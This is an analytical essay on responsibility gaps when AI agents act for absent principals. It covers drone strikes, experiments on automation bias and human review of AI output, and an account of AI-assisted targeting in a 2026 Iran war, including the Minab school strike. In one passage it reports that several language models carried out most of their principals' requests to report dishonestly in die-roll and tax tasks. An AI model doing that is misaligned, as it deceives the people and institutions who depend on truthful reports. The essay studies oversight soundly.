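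The argument also treats the programmer and the commander separately, as if one of them had to carry all the blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. This challenges premise 5, that there are no other candidates. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further, arguing that the responsibility gap for AI is really an older problem, either the problem of "many hands", in which many people each contribute a little, or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

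The voting delegate can produce an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose the association tells it to cut the youth programme only if members agree on three things: the programme costs too much, too few children attend, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The members fall into three equal groups.

| | Costs too much? | Too few children? | Better use for the money? | Should we cut it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
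| Group A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The delegate finds a two-thirds majority on each question and cuts the programme, although every member thinks it should continue. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a pay cut that comes about this way and notes that each voter can disclaim responsibility by pointing to their consistent votes. Some philosophers conclude that the group itself must be to blame. A simpler answer here is to blame the members, or whoever drafted the mandate, for choosing a bad way of counting.

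The salt flat case is different because perhaps nobody made such a mistake. If the engineers, reviewers and commander each acted properly, dividing responsibility among them creates no blame. Even if some of them made small mistakes, each person's share of the blame may be so small that punishing anyone would seem unfair.

People seem willing to blame more than one party. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the main cause. Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user's causal responsibility but hardly changed their ratings of the AI's. But the developers in these stories had skipped safety evaluations or ignored the results to make a profit, so the findings provide little evidence about how people would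 judge engineers who did their jobs well.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Another reply accepts that nobody is to blame but holds that somebody can still take responsibility afterwards. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilisation". He had in mind tragic choices, in which every option involves some moral loss. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to people who have to decide despite uncertainty they can't resolve, such as a radiologist who defers to an AI system.

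People have similar duties in ordinary life. Vallor and Vierkant imagine that you borrow a friend's car, park it safely, and see another driver scrape it and drive away. You did nothing wrong, but you owe your friend an explanation and probably some help with the police report. The commander might owe the salt worker's family an account of what happened, an apology, and an effort to prevent similar deaths.

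Leaving this entirely to her goodwill would be unsatisfactory. Da Silva's *When to fill responsibility gaps* (2024) sets out when others should call on someone to take responsibility. The threatened harm must be more than trivial, and the gap must be unavoidable or worth permitting. Addressing the harm must be possible and must serve some purpose that responsibility normally serves. There must also be reasons to call on a particular person, and no other way to achieve the same good. The salt worker's death seems to meet most of these conditions. The last is doubtful because the family might learn as much from an independent inquiry as from the commander, although an inquiry couldn't apologise for her decision.

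### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human can be blamed. On their view, if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do what cannot be done. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed.

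Critics challenge the conclusion in line 6 that nobody is to blame for a harm that calls for blame. They think people accept both parts of this conclusion because people overlook two possibilities. Some terrible events are accidents for which no blame is fitting, and in other cases someone is indirectly to blame, such as an engineer whose negligence caused a car to crash months later. They also criticise Sparrow for asking what we would say if a human being had bombed the surrendering soldiers. A machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and we don't think anything is missing when nobody blames a young child.

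The incoherence argument is less damaging to Sparrow than it looks, because he can drop the claim that blame is fitting and say only that it is wrong to kill people by means that leave nobody responsible for the deaths. This claim restricts weapons and doesn't require anyone to do the impossible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks offer a more useful alternative, the control gap. An agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. It falls short if the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not, even if the crash is just as deadly. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some weaknesses as part of being human.

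A control gap can exist before anybody gets hurt. The people who design, build and regulate a system have a duty to close the gap, and they are to blame for neglecting that duty even if luck prevents an accident. They can give the agent moral agency, which isn't practical for a drone, or put it under meaningful human control. They can also add technical safeguards, such as a second sensor that doesn't rely on heat, or restrict where people may use the agent.

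When the principal is absent, this shifts the question of blame from the strike to the preparations, which people can still change. But it needs a standard of acceptable risk, and the people who set that standard seldom face the risk themselves, as people who sleep near radars do.

### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap leaves too little blame, but organisations may also put too much on a convenient person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

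Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives as the clearest example Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, misjudging the situation and stalling the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. But automation normally did most of the flying at that altitude, so the crew had little practice at doing it by hand, and they had to take over in a storm, at night, with unreliable instruments. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the automation and decided how to train its users.

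After the strike on the salt flat, the crumple zone might be the junior officer who was watching the screen when the link failed. She was the last person in contact with the drone, and an investigator could easily ask why she had not called it back a minute earlier. The commander could also be the crumple zone if her superiors had pressed her to use a drone whose faults she could not have discovered. This is a good reason to distrust an easy answer to "who was in charge?", but it does not show that operators are always innocent. Blame is misplaced only when it exceeds what the person could have known and done.

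### Answering to the people harmed

Vallor and Vierkant attack premise 1, which requires control and knowledge. People often lack both in ordinary life. Psychological experiments suggest that hunger, unconscious bias and other influences can affect our decisions, and that we may invent the reasons we give afterwards. Yet we continue to hold one another responsible. A doctor may have no idea why she missed a diagnosis, but we still expect her to answer to the patient.

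On one account, responsibility is a skill that people maintain through other people's reactions. A patient's distress may make a doctor more careful next time, but only if the doctor is vulnerable to it, in her feelings, reputation or career. The patient is also vulnerable to the doctor's power, and both of them know it.

Now suppose an AI system makes the same wrong diagnosis, and the only medical professional involved checks samples of its results and never meets patients. The patient does not know who should answer for the error. The checker belongs to a large team, and nobody on it seems to owe this patient more than anyone else does. If one doctor had invented, built and deployed the whole system, she would clearly have to answer for the error, even if she couldn't explain it. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the main problem is a vulnerability gap.

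The responsibility gap can close only if the person who faces the victims has some power over what happens next. One counterexample is an airline desk agent who faces stranded passengers but can't rebook them, find their bags or call anyone who can. The passengers' anger may hurt her, but it can't improve the airline's decisions.

A principal who is shielded from the harm therefore loses something that might have improved her decisions. The commander may never learn the salt worker's name, and her next mandate may be no more careful than the last. Armies had this problem long before drones, since artillery officers rarely meet the people their shells hit. AI agents can make it worse by removing the crew who might have seen the damage and reported it. A member of the association may be equally shielded if she has no children and knows the youth programme only as a line in the budget.

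Being shielded does not make a principal less blameworthy. A dictator whom nobody can punish is still to blame for his crimes, and a commander who arranges not to hear about civilian deaths is more culpable for doing so. Vulnerability is better understood as part of what makes it effective to hold people responsible than as a condition for deserving blame. Vallor and Vierkant do not claim to have a full solution. One modest step would be to have the officer who sets the mandates, and can change them, hear directly from the families of the dead.

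### Who answers for the salt worker?

The positions reach the following conclusions about the strike.

| Position | Who is to blame? | What else follows? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matthias | Nobody, if no one could have predicted the failure | Society needs new rules for such harms |
| Sparrow | Possibly nobody, but the commander is responsible if the drone is like artillery | Nobody should use weapons that truly choose their targets |
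| Tracing | Nobody, because the launch was reasonable | The commander remains responsible for launching |
| Porter | Nobody, if the mission justified the risk and the principals weighed it fairly; otherwise those who failed the tests | The death is attributable to the principals at all three levels in any case |
| Many hands | Only people whose own contribution was faulty | Investigators should look beyond the commander |
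| Taking responsibility | Nobody | Someone should step forward to answer for the death |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Nobody, if the risk was acceptable; otherwise the people who left the control gap open | Close any gap before the next mission |
| Vallor and Vierkant | Possibly nobody | Someone with power over future missions must answer to the family |

These positions differ less than their wording suggests. Almost none of them implies that anyone is to blame if everyone acted with reasonable care and for a good enough purpose. The commander can be "responsible" in the sense that the launch was hers, or that she owes an explanation, without being guilty of anything.

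One disagreement is about whether following procedure is enough to avoid blame. Porter argues that it isn't, because the mission may not have been worth the risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that it isn't, because the procedure itself may have allowed too much risk. They seem right, because otherwise an organisation could escape blame by writing lenient rules and following them.

Another question is whether the lack of a guilty person wrongs the dead man. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would treat a death without fault as a tragic accident. Sparrow thinks an army owes the people it kills more than that. But part of what he demands is that grieving relatives can learn who was responsible and what their reasons were. A commander who answers fully for the launch can meet that demand without being guilty, so someone can be responsible for a death even when nobody is to blame for it.

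Ignorance also stops being an excuse once the army knows that a reflective sheet can hide a sleeping person from the detector. The army can then change the detector, search the ground by other means or keep the drone away from places where people work. If it sends the same drone out again with the same mandate and another salt worker dies, the people who knew and had the authority to stop the mission will be to blame.

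## How do people behave when they delegate to an AI or approve its decisions?

Suppose the link to the drone over the salt flat had held, and an officer had to approve the target before the drone fired. This would have protected the salt worker only if the officer had doubted the drone's report that nobody was there. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would have made that doubt less likely. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Experiments have found both, sometimes in similar tasks.

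### Approving a machine's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Participants had seen pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

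The robot disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their identification in 58% of cases, and the 423 online participants in the second did so in 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when the robot disagreed, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Even a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box led people to reverse 65% of their identifications.

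The task made deference likely, though. Holbrook and colleagues designed it to make people feel unsure and never told them whether they had been right, so they couldn't find out that the robot was useless. The people who deferred had also been less confident to begin with. It is reasonable to listen to a seemingly competent partner when you are unsure. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to machines more than to each other.

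*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared the influence of robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation with one or the other. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the robot had about as much influence as the human, which suggests that much of what people call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

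Participants deferred much less when they could check the answer themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. Participants then received advice that was randomly right or wrong from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

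Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how experience with AI affects this. People with the least AI background had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for people with the most background is limited because only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was also right, so switching was not necessarily a sign of bias.

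Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group, in 3.9% of all trials compared with 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

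Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. I put little weight on that figure.

The paper reports that the analysis kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which would produce about 524 AI-advised trials before any were excluded. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the participant had no reason to change it.

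*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides better evidence of aversion. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. This contrasts with reports that officers approved real targets in as little as twenty seconds, but an experiment may not reproduce the pressure of a campaign. Aversion is not always a mistake, since an officer who distrusts a machine's advice when many civilians could die may be showing the caution that the law expects.

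Sometimes a machine's advice makes no detectable difference to people's decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of the view through a remote gun's sight. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who carried either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often cadets decided correctly. In one set of films, cadets made many more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so correct labels could have improved their decisions. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the cadets may have ignored all the labels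 as a result. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Civilian experiments suggest that effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they already viewed AI favourably. Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

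These results are more consistent than they first appear. People tend to defer to the AI when they are unsure and can't check, or when checking is tedious, but they trust what they see when they can observe the evidence directly. An absent principal is usually in the first situation. A commander who sees only a drone's summary of a distant radar site is more like Holbrook's participants than like a gunner who can see a stranger approaching.

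### Asking a machine to cheat

Principals who delegate also have to decide what to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of honesty. They showed 597 people in the United States ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to report for them.

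| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of training examples | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

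Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort people feel when they cheat. People have to spell out the lie when they write "if the die shows one, report six", but if they turn a dial towards profit, they can leave the program to work out how to get there and avoid thinking of themselves as cheats.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose a setting at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Some participants may also have seen the middle of the dial as a reasonable compromise between two goals the experimenters had offered. The rule-writing result avoids this problem. Those participants had to state any lie explicitly, yet about a quarter of them cheated, compared with about 5% of those who did their own reporting.

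Köbis and colleagues let 390 principals write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. By the principals' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a second task, participants declared earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. Principals wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

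The behavior of human and AI agents differed much more than the instructions they received. When principals asked for complete dishonesty, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, although they lost money by refusing. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Compliance was lower in the tax task, at around 60% across the four models. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the principal's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective.

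All four models are now well out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would refuse. The experiment's finding about principals should stay relevant for longer because it doesn't depend on the model. An association that tells its budget delegate to "keep the fee down" is doing something like setting the dial in the experiment. The delegate could then hide a cost in next year's accounts without any member having to propose it. A mandate that states which methods are forbidden makes it harder for the principals to ignore how the agent meets its goal, and gives the agent the kind of specific prohibition that worked best in the experiments.

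Delegation can make people behave worse even without AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an earlier experiment in which people who chose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the agents who gave away the least. By contrast, groups in the paper's own experiment cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. Members had to pay enough into a common fund to avoid a likely loss for everyone. One explanation is that participants had to commit in advance and could not hold back later out of temptation or suspicion. This is encouraging for the budget delegate, which also acts on commitments that members make before they know what the others will do.

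Other people may not mind the delegation either. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants dealt with a language model that decided for another person. They behaved about as generously when that person had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random. This result concerns how people treat someone who delegates, so it doesn't contradict Köbis and colleagues' findings about the delegators' honesty.

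### The arithmetic of review

An organisation that worries about an agent's decisions will often ask a person to check them. Whether this reduces mistakes depends on three numbers: the AI's error rate (e), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects (d), and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides (f). The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the AI's mistakes that she misses, and the second counts the new mistakes that she adds.

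In an illustrative case, an AI handles 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the errors, which leaves 70, but she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45. The review has therefore raised the number of mistakes to 115 and the error rate from 10% to 11.5%, and the organisation has also paid for it.

Review reduces errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds, so d must be greater than f(1 − e)/e. In this example, she would have to catch more than 45% of the errors. If she caught 60%, the final error rate would be 8.5%. As the AI improves, she has to catch a larger share of its errors, as the next table shows with her rate of wrong overrides kept at 5%.

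| AI's error rate | Share of errors she must catch for review to help |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | More than 20% |
| 10% | More than 45% |
| 5% | More than 95% |
| 2% | Review can't help, even if she catches every error |

A reviewer who is useful when an organisation first adopts a system can therefore become harmful after a few upgrades, even if she does her job the same way. She may also get worse at reviewing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

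The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose the outputs are proposed strikes and the reviewer can only cancel them. The errors she misses lead to unlawful or mistaken attacks, and her wrong overrides let legitimate targets escape. With the original figures, review is still worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than one and a half times as bad as letting a legitimate target escape, and most people would put the ratio far higher. This is a good argument for keeping a weak reviewer in targeting, even where the same reviewer would do harm in a benefits office.

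An average can also fail to show who the mistakes harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially unequal.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

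Green (2022) uses such findings to argue against popular laws that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless, in his view, make it acceptable to use algorithms that would otherwise look too faulty or controversial. An agency can answer any complaint about its software by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

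Working conditions make this worse. *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A Modern War Institute article similarly argues that in combat, last-minute overrides are the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors. Even an overseer with enough time may not be judging independently. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can shape an official's attention and confidence without changing her formal authority.

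Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before it adopts the system. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let the software decide alone. Under his proposal, naming a reviewer would no longer be enough to satisfy rules such as the EU's requirement of human oversight for high-risk AI.

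Organisations could train reviewers better, give them more time and independent information, and test them, but the evidence for these remedies is uneven.

The West Point results give some support for training. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in technology and decision-making may explain why wrong advice misled them less often than the public, but they say they can't prove it. The difference could also arise because West Point selects its students, or because the cadets took the test three years after the public did. An experiment that trained a randomly chosen half of a group would be much more convincing.

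The annotation experiment suggests that effort is part of the problem, and if so, more time should help. But the experiment varied how much work a correction took, not how many cases people had to handle, so it is only indirect evidence. More time would also have done little for Holbrook's participants, because they already had no time limit and the photograph in front of them no longer showed the answer.

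Independent information probably matters most, because it gives people something to compare with the machine's output. An officer might look at the drone's imagery, for example, or a caseworker might phone the claimant. Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", such as making people think for a while before they see the AI's advice. They cite an experiment in which this reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals. But thinking first is of little use to people who have no information to check the advice against. In Holbrook and colleagues' own study, every participant gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

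Explanations may help too, but they can be hard to evaluate. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier on Security. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if people accept more of the good advice without accepting more of the bad. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or very demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

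Of the remedies, planted errors best fit the arithmetic. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An agency could similarly slip known mistakes into a reviewer's queue and, if she approved any, remove them before they took effect. The finding about constantly accurate aids gives some reason to expect that regular errors would keep her alert, but it did not come from a trial of planted errors in a real office.

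Even if planted errors didn't make an official more alert, they would let the agency measure how many errors she catches. To estimate a catch rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points, the agency would need about 80 planted errors. An official who signs 400 files in a morning would see 80 in ten mornings if one file in fifty were a test. The agency would also have to recheck a sample of her overrides to find out how often she rejects correct outputs. These measurements would supply some of the evidence Green asks for, and they might show that a particular review should stop.

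### From the laboratory to war and public office

The percentages in these experiments won't carry over directly to real decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, criticises the field's dependence on lay users and online workers, and found that about a third of the studies it examined simulated the AI instead of building one. Military cadets are closer to the relevant decision-makers, but they are not experienced officers. Surveys of senior officers, such as Lushenko's at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026), measure officers' stated trust in AI but not how they use its advice.

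The experiments may overstate how well people review advice at work, for two reasons. First, participants in the aircraft and drone tasks gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An official who approves files usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form her own. Second, the advice in those tasks was wrong very often, whereas a system in regular use may make so few mistakes that its reviewer stops looking for them.

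Real stakes could make people more careful or less careful. An officer who knows that people will die may take more care than a student earning course credit, but she may also be tired, frightened or under orders to keep up the pace. Kahn and colleagues add that the organisation may be at fault if it tells staff in its procedures to trust a system more than the system's accuracy warrants. Testing individuals one at a time will not detect this organisational problem.

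In the experiments on cheating, participants stood to gain only a few cents, and their careers were not at risk. A minister or a commander has more to gain from a vague instruction, and more to lose if someone traces the result back to her. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A hint to a subordinate leaves no record, but an agent's instructions can stay on file, and an auditor can ask why the principal chose those settings.

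## How much control did people keep in AI-assisted military targeting?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir. One of the targets was a primary school. Maven is a decision-support system: it recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. No commander had lost radio contact, so the people in charge were formally present, but it is less clear whether any of them judged the targets individually.

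### The steps of a strike

Armed forces distinguish deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance, from dynamic ones, such as a moving vehicle that a drone spots during an operation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the United States handles deliberate targets in the Middle East. US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, keeps a list that analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

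| Step | What people have to find out | What software like Maven changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Is there anything here worth examining? | Computer vision scans drone and satellite pictures for people, vehicles and buildings |
| Identifying | What is it, and who uses it? | One program combines imagery, radar and intelligence reports, and a language model summarises documents |
| Vetting | Is the intelligence correct and recent? | The software can flag old or contradictory records if somebody has built in that check |
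| Legal and collateral-damage review | Is the target lawful, and how many civilians might an attack harm? | Reviewers get the file sooner, but their answers still depend on the identification |
| Approval | Should this attack go ahead now? | The software suggests targets and ranks ways to strike them |
| Assessment | What did the weapon hit, and whom did it harm? | Image comparison can show damage, though not who was inside |

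The later steps rely heavily on the identification, so they are not fully separate checks. Once a record lists a school as a naval barracks, the lawyer reviews an attack on a naval barracks, and the collateral-damage estimate omits the children. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in ten. If they investigate the site independently, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they all read the same outdated file, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the rate could be close to one in ten.

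Maven can condense hours or days of planning into minutes. In Iran, officers seem to have used much of the time they saved to strike more targets rather than to examine each one more closely. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks operators have far too little time to check that the targets are legitimate.

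The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users above 100,000. The language model in the table is Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

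### Minab: what is established

Late in the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children.

Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, none older than 13. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, announced a total of 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. He was correcting an earlier official figure of 168, which still appears in many reports, sometimes as the total and sometimes as the number of children. Taheri counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, though journalists often call the school a girls' school.

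The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

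In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the possibility that the missiles had missed the military base next door (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It accused US forces of recklessness for failing to do everything feasible to verify the target, but not of knowingly attacking children. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also had to work without American evidence; it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

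Public images partly explain the mistake. The school building once stood inside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis, which found that by 2016 a wall separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

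### Minab: what officials have told reporters

Much less is certain about what happened inside the US military, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and officials have described it only anonymously. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg.

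US databases had listed the site as military for years. One analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw the notes. Planners also relied on outdated satellite images. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to point out old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

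The military had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. Across the Defense Department, teams that work to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site before the launch. To check 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one person working without a break would have 86 seconds for each, while ten people would have a little over 14 minutes. The school's location was fixed, so staff could have started checking earlier. But in 2025 the Trump administration had ended the programme that called for such work, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The programme began in 2022 and included real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack.

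Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

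Both accounts could be true of different people. Analysts may have trusted Maven to warn them about old records while commanders disregarded another system's warnings. Automation bias, which appeared in experiments mainly when people couldn't check an answer themselves, might explain the analysts' mistake but not the commanders' decision, because someone who overrules a warning is not deferring to a machine. Better alerts could have helped the analysts, but not if commanders were free to ignore them.

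### Did the software choose the school?

The most disputed claim is that Maven recommended the site. Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Six months earlier, Albergotti had reported that former officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target list. Albergotti added that AI probably would not have made this error, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

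These accounts differ, but in all of them people had put the site on the list long before anyone entered it into Maven. If Maven then recommended the site, it was ranking an existing false record rather than finding a new target. Planners might have chosen the site for the first day anyway. The unpublished report may show whether the recommendation affected their choice.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief is weak evidence because he retired long before this war. But he is probably right, because Pentagon officials say human commanders decide on every strike and nobody has produced evidence that Maven launched anything.

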